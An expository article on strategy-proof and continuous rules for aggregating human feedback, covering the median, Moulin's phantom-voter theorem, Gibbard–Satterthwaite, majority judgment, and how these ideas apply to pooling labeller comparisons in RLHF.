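# Strategy-proofness and continuity of rules for pooling human feedback

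## What does it mean to pool human feedback and to manipulate it?

Pooling human feedback means merging several people's judgements into one result. A conference does this when it combines referees' scores for a paper into one, and an AI company does it when it trains a language model on many people's preferences. Scholars have studied such merging since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections, and the field is now called social choice theory. One of its oldest concerns is that people who know how the merging works and care about the result may misreport what they think.

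Suppose three reviewers think a paper deserves 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and an editor averages the scores they report. If all three report what they think, the paper gets 6. If the third reviewer reports 10 instead, the average rises to (4 + 6 + 10)/3, or about 6.67, which is closer to the 8 she wants.

The other reviewers can misreport too. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10. The first reviewer, who wants a 4, reports 0, and the average drops to 5.33. The second reviewer, who wants a 6, then reports 8 to bring the average back to 6. At that point nobody can do better by changing only their own report, because the first and third reviewers have reached the ends of the scale and the second has the average she wants. The paper gets the same score as it would from honest reports, but no one could recover the true scores of 4, 6 and 8 from the reports of 0, 8 and 10. The average doesn't always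 return to its honest value, either. With true scores of 4, 5 and 9, the honest average is also 6, but the same kind of misreporting leads to an average of 5.

An *aggregation rule* is a function $f$ that takes everyone's reports $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and returns one result, such as a score, a list of scores or a trained model. A person's *ideal point* is the result that he or she would choose if alone, and in the simplest models the person wants the result as close to it as possible. A *misreport* is a report that differs from what the person thinks, made to bring the result closer to what that person wants. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no one can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $t_i$ for the ideal point of person $i$ and $r_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone else. Strategy-proofness then means that

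$$|f(t_i, r_{-i}) - t_i| \;\le\; |f(r_i, r_{-i}) - t_i|$$

for every person $i$, every set of other reports $r_{-i}$ and every alternative report $r_i$. Where distance is the wrong yardstick, the person's own ranking of results takes its place: the honest report must give a result that the person likes at least as much as the result of any other report. Averaging fails the test when the other reports are 4 and 6, since honesty leaves the third reviewer 2 points from her ideal and a report of 10 leaves her 1.33 points away. One such failure is enough. A weaker property allows small failures: a rule is *approximately strategy-proof* if the gain from misreporting never exceeds a stated amount $\varepsilon$.

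Strategy-proofness is a strict requirement because it must hold for every set of other reports. A would-be manipulator usually has to guess what the others will report, and Grossi (2021) concedes in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* that assuming full knowledge of their ballots is generally unrealistic. He defends the assumption for small committees, for elections with good polls, and as a worst case, because the designer of a rule cannot know how much a manipulator knows. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) point out in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that under a strategy-proof rule, honesty remains a person's best course even when his or her beliefs about the others are wrong.

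Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give several reasons why manipulation can be harmful even if everyone can do it. People put effort into outguessing one another that they could have put into something better, and those who know less about the likely votes have less effect on the outcome. An option that almost everybody likes can lose because each voter expects the others to abandon it, and the ballots then won't show how popular it was. Grossi recounts that the French Academy of Sciences tried a points system associated with its member Borda and dropped it because voters could manipulate it. Borda replied that his scheme was "intended for only honest men."

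The inequality in the definition concerns the score a person wants, whereas the editor would like to know what score the person thinks the paper deserves. The two are the same in the example, since each reviewer wants the paper to get the score she thinks it deserves. They differ for a reviewer who thinks that a rival's paper deserves 7 and wants it to get 0. His ideal point is 0, and a strategy-proof rule gives him no reason to report anything else. Such a rule protects the editor from people who exaggerate to pull the result toward their honest opinion, but it does not make a partisan reviewer impartial.

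### Strategic, careless and hostile feedback

Feedback can also be bad without anyone trying to get a better result. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study ChatGPT's comparison mode, in which the service occasionally shows a user two answers to the same query and asks which is better. Nothing obliges the user to read them. Cai and Li describe each user by an attentiveness level $\eta$ between 0 and 1. If a share $p$ of the whole population would prefer answer A, the user picks A with probability

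$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(p - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

If the population picks A with probability $p = 0.6$, a fully attentive user does the same, a user with attentiveness $\eta = 0$ picks A half the time, and a half-attentive user picks A 55 per cent of the time. Strategy-proofness does not fix this, because carelessness is not a response to an incentive that a better rule could remove. Cai and Li instead draw the two answers from different models, one of them stronger, estimate each user's attentiveness from how often he or she favours the stronger model, and discard the labels of those who seem to be guessing.

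Hostile feedback is intended to do damage. Someone who wants the paper's score to be as wrong as possible, in either direction, has no ideal point to report, so the inequality above offers no protection against them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) separates the two problems for this reason. Work on hostile feedback typically assumes that an attacker has corrupted some fraction of the data and seeks estimates that are robust to the corruption, while work on strategic feedback seeks rules that give self-interested people no reason to misreport. A hostile participant can send the same numbers as a strategic one, but only the strategic participant loses the motive to misreport when doing so no longer benefits them.

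All of this assumes that people have an honest report to give. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the answers people give as feedback for training language models often correspond to no genuine preference, particularly on complex and value-laden questions. It recommends that researchers establish whether stable preferences exist before they argue about how to combine them. If that is right, strategy-proofness applies less widely than its definition suggests, because a person with no settled view has no true report to compare with a dishonest one.

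### The forms that feedback takes

A single rating, like the reviewers' scores, is the simplest kind of report. Often the organiser asks for several ratings, such as one each for a paper's originality, clarity and soundness, or shows two outputs and asks only which is better. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) adds comparisons among more than two outputs, and demonstrations, in which a person writes the desired output. A comparison is easier to make than a demonstration but carries much less information. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a current source. The user prefers the second answer, but the record doesn't show whether accuracy or the advice decided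 it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training a model to produce outputs that people prefer, usually uses comparisons. In the standard version, as Liu and colleagues describe it, developers start with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then show *labellers*, the people whose judgements are used in training, pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which answer each labeller prefers. They fit a reward model to these records, a function $r(x, y)$ that assigns a score to answer $y$ given prompt $x$. The usual assumption is that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{-d})$, where $d = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$. This probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and about 73 per cent if $y_1$ scores one point higher. Finally, the developers use reinforcement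 learning to adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version, because a model that does so may exploit errors in the reward model.

Pooling happens when a single reward function has to fit everybody's comparisons, but Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the whole process from comparisons to trained model as the aggregation rule, because labellers care about the reward function only for its effect on how the model behaves. A labeller can't exaggerate in a single comparison, as one could by giving a score of 10 instead of 8, but can answer many comparisons as if he or she had different tastes. Since answers are partly random, Kleine Buening and colleagues call a labeller honest if the labels follow the probabilities implied by his or her own reward function, and strategic if they follow those of some other reward function.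 A rule is strategy-proof if the honest pattern of answers does at least as well for the labeller in expectation as any other pattern. They didn't define honesty by individual labels because a labeller who flips an answer after the fact may only be correcting noise.

### Continuity and influence

A rule is *continuous* if its result changes only slightly when the reports change slightly. A convenient way to put a number on this is a Lipschitz inequality, which caps the rate of change. For two sets of reports $r$ and $s$,

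$$|f(r) - f(s)| \;\le\; L \sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_i - s_i|,$$

where $L$ is a fixed constant. For the average, $L = 1/n$: if one of three reviewers raises her score by 0.3, the result rises by 0.1. Any rule that satisfies such an inequality is continuous. An editor who rounds the average to the nearest whole number has a rule that satisfies it for no $L$ at all, because two sets of reports can lie as close together as one likes on either side of an average of 6.5 and still produce a 6 and a 7.

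A person's *influence* is the most that he or she can move the result by changing his or her report. If the rule is the average and scores run from 0 to 10, each of three reviewers has an influence of about 3.33, and each of a thousand has an influence of 0.01. Low influence and continuity are different properties, and neither guarantees the other. On a scale with no upper or lower limit, the average is still continuous, with the same $L$, but a single reviewer can move it any distance by reporting a large enough number. On a scale of finite width $W$, the Lipschitz inequality does limit influence, to at most $LW$. A rule can also have low influence without being continuous. If a thousand reviewers score from 0 to 10 and their average is rounded to the nearest hundredth, no one can move the result by more than 0.01, but a tiny change in one report can make it jump by that amount.

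A rule can be continuous and limit each reviewer's influence without being strategy-proof. The average of three scores has both properties, but the third reviewer still gains by reporting 10 instead of their true score.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In elections, even a cleverer rule generally cannot remove the incentive to misreport preferences altogether. Conitzer and Walsh give a small example of this incentive. Three voters choose among options a, b and c. The option with the most first places wins, and ties go to the option that comes earlier in the alphabet. The first voter puts a on top and the second puts b on top. The third likes c best, then b, then a. If she votes honestly, the three-way tie goes to a, her least favourite, but if she puts b first, b wins.

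Replacing this voting rule with another will not solve the problem. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that any rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance is either open to this sort of manipulation or *dictatorial*, provided that people may hold any ranking and at least three different results can occur. A dictatorial rule always gives one fixed person his or her favourite among the possible results.

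Each condition matters. With only two possible results, majority vote is strategy-proof, because voting against one's favourite can only hurt it. Allowing chance makes a few more kinds of rule strategy-proof. One such rule draws a ballot at random and selects that voter's first choice, and another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. But Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that when voters submit rankings without ties, every strategy-proof rule with chance is a lottery over rules that each either depend on one person's ballot alone or confine the outcome to two fixed options. He judged all such lotteries "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide.

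The remaining condition, that people may hold any ranking, fails when reviewers judge a result by its distance from an ideal point. Someone whose ideal is 8, for example, cannot prefer a 4 to a 6. Such preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the possible results lie on a line and get worse as they move away from the ideal point on either side. They need not be symmetric, so a person whose ideal is 6 may prefer 4 to 7, or 7 to 4. Distance from the ideal is the special case in which equal misses above and below count the same. Of the six ways to rank the results 4, 6 and 8, single-peakedness excludes the two that put 6 last. Of the nearly 40 million ways to rank the whole numbers from 0 to 10, it allows only 1,024.

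The proof of the theorem in Grossi's notes shows why this helps. A crucial step uses a situation in which some people rank x over y over z, others y over z over x, and others z over x over y, so each option comes last for somebody. But if the options lie on a line, one of them sits between the other two, and nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks that middle option last. The situation therefore cannot arise, and this proof of impossibility no longer works. Strategy-proof rules that treat everyone alike do exist on this restricted domain, the best known being the median of the reports. However, the restriction does not make every rule strategy-proof, since all three reviewers in the opening example have single-peaked preferences and averaging still rewards the one who exaggerates.

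An organiser also cannot impose single-peaked preferences on people who do not have them. A reviewer might like to see a paper score 9 or 2, because either score decides whether it is accepted, and dislike a 5 because it leads to weeks of discussion. Conitzer and Walsh consider invalidating ballots that are not single-peaked, but reject the idea because it would only force voters with other preferences to misreport them.

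## Why does the median resist misreporting when the mean does not?

The median of an odd number of scores is the middle score when they are listed in order. For 4, 6 and 8 it is 6, the same as the mean, but with the median no reviewer can gain by misreporting. If the third reviewer, who wants an 8, reports 10 or any other score of 6 or more, the median is still 6. If she reports less than 6, the median falls to her report or to 4, whichever is higher, and is then further from 8. The first reviewer, who wants a 4, can raise the median by reporting more than 6, but he cannot lower it. The second reviewer already has the score she wants.

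The argument works for any odd number $n$ of people. Let $m$ be the median of their reports, and suppose that person $i$ reports honestly and has an ideal point above $m$. At least $(n+1)/2$ of the reports are $m$ or lower, and none of them is $i$'s. These reports are a majority, so if $i$ changes their report, the median can only fall or stay at $m$. With single-peaked preferences, every result below $m$ is worse for $i$ than $m$. The same reasoning applies in reverse to someone whose ideal point is below $m$, and someone whose ideal point is $m$ has nothing to gain. The argument holds whether or not the other reports are honest.

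People can't gain by misreporting together, either. A group can push the median above $m$ only if at least one member who honestly reported $m$ or less reports more than $m$ instead, and that member would be worse off with a higher median. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), when preferences are single-peaked, any rule that no individual can manipulate also can't be manipulated by a group in a way that benefits all its members.

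A person's *menu*, or option set, consists of the results she can bring about while the others' reports stay fixed. When the other two scores are 4 and 6, the third reviewer's menu under the median runs from 4 to 6, and the median is always the point on it closest to her report. If her true score is 8, reporting it gives her 6, the best result available to her. Under the mean, on a scale from 0 to 10, her menu runs from 3.33 to 6.67, and she has to exaggerate to get the result she likes best.

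With an even number of people there are two middle scores, and the organiser must decide in advance whether the lower or the upper one counts. Averaging them, as is common, restores the incentive to misreport. If four reviewers report 3, 5, 8 and 9, the average of the middle two is 6.5, and the reviewer who wants 8 can raise it to 7 by reporting 9.

### Moulin's theorem

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of people and single-peaked preferences, the median ideal point wins a majority vote against any other result. Everyone at or above the median prefers it to anything lower, everyone at or below it prefers it to anything higher, and each group is a majority. Black also noted that the rule is strategy-proof. In 1980, Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules are strategy-proof.

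Moulin's theorem concerns rules that are *anonymous*, which means that the result stays the same if people swap reports. Suppose that $n$ people may have any single-peaked preferences over positions on a line, and that the rule uses only their ideal points. Then the rule is strategy-proof and anonymous if and only if there are $n+1$ fixed numbers $\alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_n$ such that

$$f(r_1, \dots, r_n) = \operatorname{med}(r_1, \dots, r_n, \alpha_0, \dots, \alpha_n).$$

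The fixed numbers are called *phantom reports*. The organiser chooses them before seeing any real report, then takes the median of the real and phantom reports together. The phantoms may lie at the ends of the scale, or at plus or minus infinity if the scale has no ends, as long as they are not all at the same infinity. The combined list has $2n+1$ numbers, so it always has a single middle one.

A second version requires the result to be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other result would suit everyone better, and needs only $n-1$ phantoms. On a line, a Pareto efficient result must lie between the lowest and the highest ideal point. The median always lies in this range when there are fewer phantoms than people, because the phantoms alone cannot fill half of the list. Adding one phantom at each end of the scale turns a rule of this kind into the first form without changing the result.

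Requiring the rule to use only ideal points excludes some strategy-proof rules, such as a majority vote between a score of 2 and a score of 8. No reviewer can gain by misreporting in such a vote, but an editor can't run it on ideal points alone, because a reviewer whose ideal is 5 might prefer either score. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) shows that for a strategy-proof rule, using only ideal points is equivalent to having no gaps in the set of possible results. An efficient rule must be able to return every score, so the efficient version of the theorem doesn't need the requirement as a separate condition.

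With three reviewers, the efficient version has two phantoms. Suppose a strict editor sets them at 3 and 5. For real scores of 4, 6 and 8, the full list is 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, and the paper gets a 5. The reviewers who want a 6 and an 8 would like a higher score, but their reports are already above 5, so raising them changes nothing. The reviewer who wants a 4 would like a lower score, but if he reports 0, the list is 0, 3, 5, 6, 8 and the median is still 5. The phantoms work like two extra reviewers whose reports are fixed, so the proof for the plain median also covers this rule. They affect the score only when the real reviewers disagree, so if all three report 8, the paper gets an 8.

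Other choices of phantoms produce familiar rules. The real scores in every row below are 4, 6 and 8, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Phantoms | Full list in order | Result | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | minimum |
| 10 and 10 | 4, 6, 8, 10, 10 | 8 | maximum |
| 0 and 10 | 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | plain median |
| 5, 5, 5 and 5 | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | always 5 |

More generally, $k-1$ phantoms at the top of the scale and $n-k$ at the bottom give the $k$th lowest score. The constant rule gives the paper a 5 even if every reviewer wants an 8, so it isn't efficient and needs all $n+1$ phantoms. The theorem therefore gives the organiser a family of rules to choose from, some of them useless, and doesn't single out the median as the best.

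### Where the phantoms come from

The harder half of the theorem is that no other rules qualify. Jennings and colleagues explain why in a way that also accounts for the number $n+1$. Suppose someone's report is below the result of a strategy-proof rule, and they lower it further. If this lowered the result, a person whose ideal point was the original report, and who strongly disliked anything higher, would gain by reporting the lower number. If it raised the result, a person whose ideal point was the lower number would gain by reporting the original one. So the result cannot change, and reporting the bottom of the scale would have the same effect. Likewise, anyone whose report is above the result could report the top of the scale without changing the result.

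A strategy-proof rule is therefore determined by its results when every report is at either the top or the bottom of the scale. If the rule is also anonymous, those results depend only on how many people report the top, which can be any number from 0 to $n$. The $n+1$ possible results are the phantoms. Under the strict editor's rule, the paper gets a 3 if one reviewer reports 10 and the others 0, and a 5 if two report 10.

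Jennings and colleagues apply the same idea to rules that don't treat everyone alike, such as one that counts the chair's score twice. These rules depend on who chose the top, not only on how many did, so three reviewers require eight numbers instead of four. Any such list defines a strategy-proof rule if no number falls when one more person moves from the bottom to the top. The result is still a median of the reports and $n+1$ phantoms, but which of the numbers serve as phantoms depends on who gave the highest scores.

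Moulin's formula needs four phantoms for three reviewers and 31 for thirty, and it doesn't link the two lists. Jennings and colleagues also handle panels of different sizes by replacing the phantoms with a *grading curve*, a function $g$ that assigns a share of the panel to each score. The result is the highest score $y$ for which at least a share $g(y)$ of the reviewers reported $y$ or more. For an odd panel, setting $g(y) = 1/2$ throughout gives the plain median. Jennings and colleagues prove that an organiser can use one curve for panels of every size exactly when the rule is consistent, meaning that if two panels both produce a 6, the combined panel does too.

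### Grading by the median

In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) built a voting method called majority judgment on the median. Voters grade each candidate on a shared scale, such as Great, Good, Average, Poor and Terrible, instead of ranking them. A candidate's *majority-grade* is the highest grade that more than half of the voters think the candidate meets or exceeds. This is the median for an odd number of voters and the lower of the two middle grades for an even number. The candidate with the highest majority-grade wins.

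Ties are common with so few grades. To break them, the organiser removes one copy of the majority-grade from each tied candidate's list and finds the majority-grade of what remains, repeating this until the candidates' majority-grades differ. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) gives the example of a candidate with grades 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9, whose successive majority-grades are 6, 5, 7, 2 and 9.

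Balinski and Laraki, who consider juries as well as elections, cite a judge who tried to manipulate the pairs figure skating at the 2002 Olympics. They explain that competitions often drop the highest and lowest grades to guard against this. Averaging the remaining grades weakens the incentive to misreport but does not remove it. Suppose five judges think a performance deserves 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If all report honestly, the average without the extremes is 6. If the judge who thinks it deserves 8 reports 10 instead, only one of the two 10s is dropped, and the average rises to 6.67.

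Majority judgment has no phantoms because Balinski and Laraki require the final grade to rise whenever every judge raises their grade. Phantoms inside the scale can prevent this. Under the strict editor's rule, for example, scores of 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 still give a 5. Jennings and colleagues show that the only anonymous strategy-proof rules that meet this requirement are those that always pick the $k$th highest grade, for some fixed $k$. These rules also suit grades expressed in words, since they need only the order of the grades, not the distances between them. The reason to choose the middle grade is that, as *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections* (2023) points out, a majority would reject a grade above the median, and at least half would object to one below it.

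Under the median, a voter can't bring a candidate's grade closer to the one she thinks it deserves by misreporting, but she can still change who wins. Suppose a voter cares more about who wins than about the grades, and thinks candidate A deserves a 7 and candidate B a 6. The other two voters both give A a 5, and they give B a 4 and an 8. If she reports honestly, A's median is 5 and B's is 6, so B wins. If she gives B a 0 instead, B's median moves away from the 6 she thinks B deserves and drops to 4, so A wins.

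### What the median throws away

The median does not depend on how far the other scores lie from it. Scores of 0, 6 and 6 have the same median as scores of 6, 6 and 10, although their means are 4 and 7.33. An editor would probably want to know that one reviewer thought the first paper worthless and another thought the second one perfect. Using the median of whole-number scores also leaves many papers tied.

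The median is strategy-proof because it ignores these distances. If the result depended on how far above 6 the third reviewer's score lay, she could raise the result by reporting a higher number, so she would have a reason to exaggerate. The argument about extreme reports shows that the same is true of every strategy-proof rule that uses only ideal points. The editor can still look at the scores that the median ignores, but if those scores influence the decision, reviewers again have a reason to distort them.

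The same trade-off appears in the errors that the two rules minimise. Suppose that an editor wants a score $y$ that is as close as possible to all the reports together. One way to measure the total error is to square each distance,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y - r_i)^2,$$

and another is to add up the distances as they are,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y - r_i|.$$

The mean minimises the total squared error, $\sum_i (y - r_i)^2$. The derivative of this sum is $2\sum_i (y - r_i)$, which is zero when $y$ is the average of the reports. The median minimises the total absolute error, $\sum_i |y - r_i|$. If $y$ rises slightly, its distance from every report below it grows and its distance from every report above it shrinks by the same amount, so moving $y$ towards the side with more reports reduces the total absolute error. With scores of 4, 5 and 9, the mean of 6 has a squared error of 14 and an absolute error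 of 6, while the median of 5 has a squared error of 17 and an absolute error of 5.

Each report in effect pulls the result toward itself. Under squared error the pull grows with distance, so people can pull harder by exaggerating. Under absolute error every report pulls equally hard however far away it is, so exaggerating achieves nothing. Jennings and colleagues prove that any rule that minimises the sum of the distances raised to a power greater than 1 is open to manipulation.

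If a result twice as far from someone's ideal point is twice as bad for that person, the median is both strategy-proof and best for the group. If large misses are disproportionately bad, the mean of the true scores would be better, but reviewers may not report their true scores if the editor uses the mean. A compromise is the linear median, which Andrew Jennings introduced in his thesis, *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions*. It spaces the phantoms evenly along the scale, so for three reviewers on a scale from 0 to 10 they lie at 3.33 and 6.67. If two reviewers report 0 and one reports 10, the plain median is 0, while the linear median is 3.33, the same as the mean. The linear median is the only strategy-proof rule that agrees with the mean whenever all the reports lie at the ends of the scale. When the editor uses the mean and reviewers exaggerate,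 the result can end up at the linear median of their true scores.

Jennings and colleagues also show that if people's ideal points are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, the linear median has the lowest expected squared error of any anonymous strategy-proof rule that can return every score. Real scores are rarely spread evenly, and minimizing the error for a different distribution requires different phantoms. The linear median still ignores many of the distances that the plain median ignores. For example, it returns 6 both for scores of 0, 6 and 6 and for scores of 6, 6 and 10.

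## Must a strategy-proof rule be continuous?

Every rule in Moulin's family is continuous, because the median of a list changes only slightly when the numbers in the list change slightly. Other strategy-proof rules can jump. If people care only about how far the result lies from their ideal point, a strategy-proof rule jumps exactly when the set of results it can return has gaps. A rule on a line that uses only ideal points can't jump at all if it must also be strategy-proof for people who mind a miss on one side more than an equal miss on the other.

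A continuous rule need not be strategy-proof. The mean is continuous, but people can gain by exaggerating their reports. Continuity is still useful because it keeps a rule stable when people measure or communicate their reports imprecisely, as Jia (2026) notes in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, a preprint from September. For example, a reviewer may waver between 4.9 and 5.1 for no good reason, and under a continuous rule this hardly affects the paper's score.

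### Two rules that jump

Suppose three reviewers score a paper from 0 to 10, but the editor can return only a 0 or a 10. The editor counts every score of 5 or less as a vote for 0 and every higher score as a vote for 10, and the majority decides. With scores of 2, 4.9 and 9, the paper gets a 0. If the reviewer who gave 4.9 reports 5.1 instead, it gets a 10.

No reviewer who cares only about the distance between the result and her true score can gain by misreporting here. The reviewer whose true score is 4.9 prefers 0 to 10 because it is slightly closer, and her honest report counts as a vote for 0. A misreport either leaves her vote unchanged or switches it to 10. A reviewer whose true score is exactly 5 is indifferent between the two results.

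The jump can also be much smaller. Suppose the editor takes the median and rounds it to the nearest whole number, with halves going up. Reports of 6, 6.4 and 7 give a 6, but if the middle reviewer moves from 6.4 to 6.6, the paper gets a 7. This rule is also strategy-proof for reviewers who care only about how far the result is from the score they believe is right, because it always returns one of the closest whole numbers to a reviewer's report that she can bring about.

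Jumps also occur in a method for combining referees' scores on several criteria and in some strategy-proof rules for training language models on pooled comparisons.

### The menu argument

In both examples, the result jumps because someone's menu of attainable results has a gap. When the other two reviewers disagree in the vote between 0 and 10, the third reviewer's menu contains only 0 and 10.

The argument connecting menus with continuity works in any number of dimensions. Let each report be a point in the Euclidean space $\mathbb{R}^d$, such as a list of $d$ scores, and let $\lVert a-b\rVert$ be the straight-line distance between $a$ and $b$. Everyone prefers results closer to their ideal point. Fix all the reports except one, and let $M$ be the remaining person's menu.

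Under a strategy-proof rule, a person who reports $a$ must get one of the points in the menu $M$ closest to $a$. If $M$ contained a closer point $y$, some other report $b$ would produce it, and a person whose ideal point was $a$ would gain by reporting $b$. The menu also contains its own boundary. If $M$ has points arbitrarily close to $z$, a person whose ideal point is $z$ must get a result at least as close to $z$ as all of them, so the result must be $z$ itself.

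Now suppose that $M$ is *convex*, which means that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. On a line, this means that it has no gaps. For example, when the other two reports are 4 and 6, the plain median's menu is the interval from 4 to 6. As the third report rises from 0 to 10, the result stays at 4 until the report reaches 4, follows the report up to 6, and then stays at 6, so it never moves further than the report does.

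The same is true in more dimensions. Let $p$ be the point of $M$ nearest to $a$, and let $q$ be the point nearest to $b$. The segment from $p$ to $q$ lies inside $M$, so a small step from $p$ towards $q$ cannot lead closer to $a$. The angle at $p$ between the directions to $a$ and to $q$ is therefore at least 90 degrees, unless two of the points coincide. The same reasoning applies at $q$, with $b$ in place of $a$. In terms of inner products,

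$$\langle a-p,\; q-p\rangle \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \langle b-q,\; p-q\rangle \le 0.$$

Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives

$$\lVert p-q\rVert^2 \;\le\; \langle a-b,\; p-q\rangle \;\le\; \lVert a-b\rVert\,\lVert p-q\rVert,$$

and hence $\lVert p-q\rVert \le \lVert a-b\rVert$. Moving from $a$ to $b$ never moves the nearest point by more than the distance between them.

To compare two complete sets of reports $r$ and $s$, change one report at a time. If every menu is convex, each change moves the result by no more than that person's report moved, so

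$$\lVert f(r)-f(s)\rVert \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert r_i-s_i\rVert.$$

This is the Lipschitz inequality from the definition of continuity, with $L=1$. The argument fails if a menu on a line contains 4 and 6 but nothing between them, because the nearest point jumps from 4 to 6 as the report passes 5.

### Continuity and the range of the rule

A rule's *range* is the set of all the results it can return. When people care only about distance, a strategy-proof rule is continuous if and only if its range is convex. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken proved this for the plane in 1993, and Jia extends it to every finite number of dimensions, though so far only in a recent preprint. The theorem assumes that people can report any point in the space. On a line, it also holds when reports are limited to a scale from 0 to 10, because the organiser can treat any report beyond an end of the scale as a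 report at that end.

The vote between 0 and 10 can return only two results, and the rounded median can return only whole numbers, so both can jump. The rule that always returns 5 never jumps, and its range is a single point, which counts as convex. A *unanimous* rule, one that returns the common report whenever everyone agrees, can return every point, so it is continuous if it is strategy-proof. The rounded median isn't unanimous, because it returns 6 when all three reports are 6.4.

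One half of the theorem, that a continuous strategy-proof rule has a convex range, follows from how the rule behaves when everyone submits the same report. Suppose that some set of reports gives the result $y$. Anyone whose ideal point is $y$ could get $y$ by submitting their report from this set, so strategy-proofness requires that honestly reporting $y$ also gives $y$. Replacing the reports with $y$ one at a time therefore never changes the result, so the rule returns $y$ when everyone reports $y$. By changing the common report one person at a time, Jia also shows that when everyone reports $a$, the result is a point of the range nearest to $a$.

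If the range isn't convex, then by a theorem of Bunt and Motzkin some point $a$ has at least two nearest points in the range. On a line, the midpoint of a gap is such a point. Moving $a$ slightly towards either of the two nearest points makes that one the only nearest point, so a very small change in the common report can make the result jump from one to the other.

The other half is harder because one person's menu is usually only part of the range, so it could have a gap even when the range is convex. An example with two reviewers shows why strategy-proofness prevents this on a line. Suppose the range is the whole scale from 0 to 10, but when the second reviewer reports 2, the first reviewer's menu contains 4 and 8 and nothing between them. If the first reviewer reports 7, the result is 8. The second reviewer, who wants 2, could then report 7 as well. Since 7 is in the range, two reports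 of 7 give 7, which is closer to 2 than 8 is. She gains by misreporting, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

The same argument works in reverse if the second reviewer's report lies above the gap. Her report can't lie inside the gap either, because if she reported 6, the first reviewer could get 6 by reporting it too, and 6 would be on his menu.

In higher dimensions a menu can fail to be convex in more complicated ways, for example by having the shape of a crescent. For a rule with two people, Jia studies the function

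$$u(a) \;=\; \max_{y \in M}\,\bigl(\langle a, y\rangle - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y\rVert^2\bigr),$$

where $M$ is again one person's menu. The point $y$ that achieves the maximum is the one nearest to $a$, because $\lVert a-y\rVert^2$ equals $\lVert a\rVert^2$ minus twice the expression in brackets. As a maximum of linear functions of $a$, $u$ is convex, and its slope at $a$ is the result that the rule returns. A jump in the result would therefore be a kink in $u$.

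Jia rules out such kinks by comparing the slopes of the two people's functions as their reports approach each other. When the reports meet, the result is the point of the whole range nearest to the common report. Because the range is convex, the result can't move further than the common report does. Together with the slope comparison, this limits how fast the result can respond to either person alone. For larger groups, Jia treats people who submit a common report as one person, starting with the whole group and removing one member at a time.

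### When preferences can be lopsided

Jennings and colleagues prove that every strategy-proof rule on a line is continuous, without assuming anything about the range. The vote between 0 and 10 is not a counterexample, because they use a stricter definition of strategy-proofness. Suppose that person $i$ changes their report from $r_i$ to some other number, and that this changes the full list of reports from $r$ to $s$. The definition requires that

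$$f(s) \ge f(r) \ge r_i \qquad\text{or}\qquad f(s) \le f(r) \le r_i.$$

If the result lies above someone's honest report, they can only leave it where it is or push it higher by changing their report. They can't move it below their ideal point, however far below it would land. Economists usually call this *uncompromisingness*.

The vote between 0 and 10 fails this condition. With other scores of 2 and 9, a reviewer whose true score is 4.9 gets a 0 if she is honest and a 10 if she reports 5.1, so she can move the result from one side of her ideal point to the other. This doesn't benefit her if she cares only about distance, but single-peaked preferences can be lopsided. If she thinks an undeserved 0 would badly hurt the paper's authors and an undeserved 10 would do little harm, she prefers the 10 and can get it by misreporting. Likewise, under the rounded median, a reviewer whose true score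 is 6.4 may prefer a 7 to a 6 and report 6.6.

Asking each reviewer directly whether they prefer a 0 or a 10 would make the vote strategy-proof again, but Jennings and colleagues consider only rules that use ideal points. The original vote meets their definition if 0 and 10 are the only scores on the scale, because then no report can change by less than 10, and a change of 10 in the result is no longer out of proportion to the change in the report.

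In their proof of continuity, someone raises a report from $r_i$ to $s_i$. If the new result lies above the new report, or the old result lay below the old report, the definition implies that the result is unchanged. Otherwise both results lie between $r_i$ and $s_i$. In each case the result moves no further than the report. Changing the reports one at a time then gives the same inequality as the menu argument.

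Continuity can also replace the assumption in Moulin's theorem that a rule uses only voters' ideal points. Ching showed in 1997 that this substitution leads to the same family of medians. Protopapas (2018), in *On strategy-proofness and single-peakedness*, finds that the substitution can fail for rules that return an interval of positions instead of a single one, but that it works if the rule also satisfies voter sovereignty, which means that voters can bring about any of the possible outcomes.

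### Sensitivity is not manipulability

A continuous strategy-proof rule, such as the median, can still react strongly to a single person. Suppose five reviewers report 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. If one reviewer changes their report from 0 to 10, the median rises from 0 to 10, while the mean rises only from 4 to 6.

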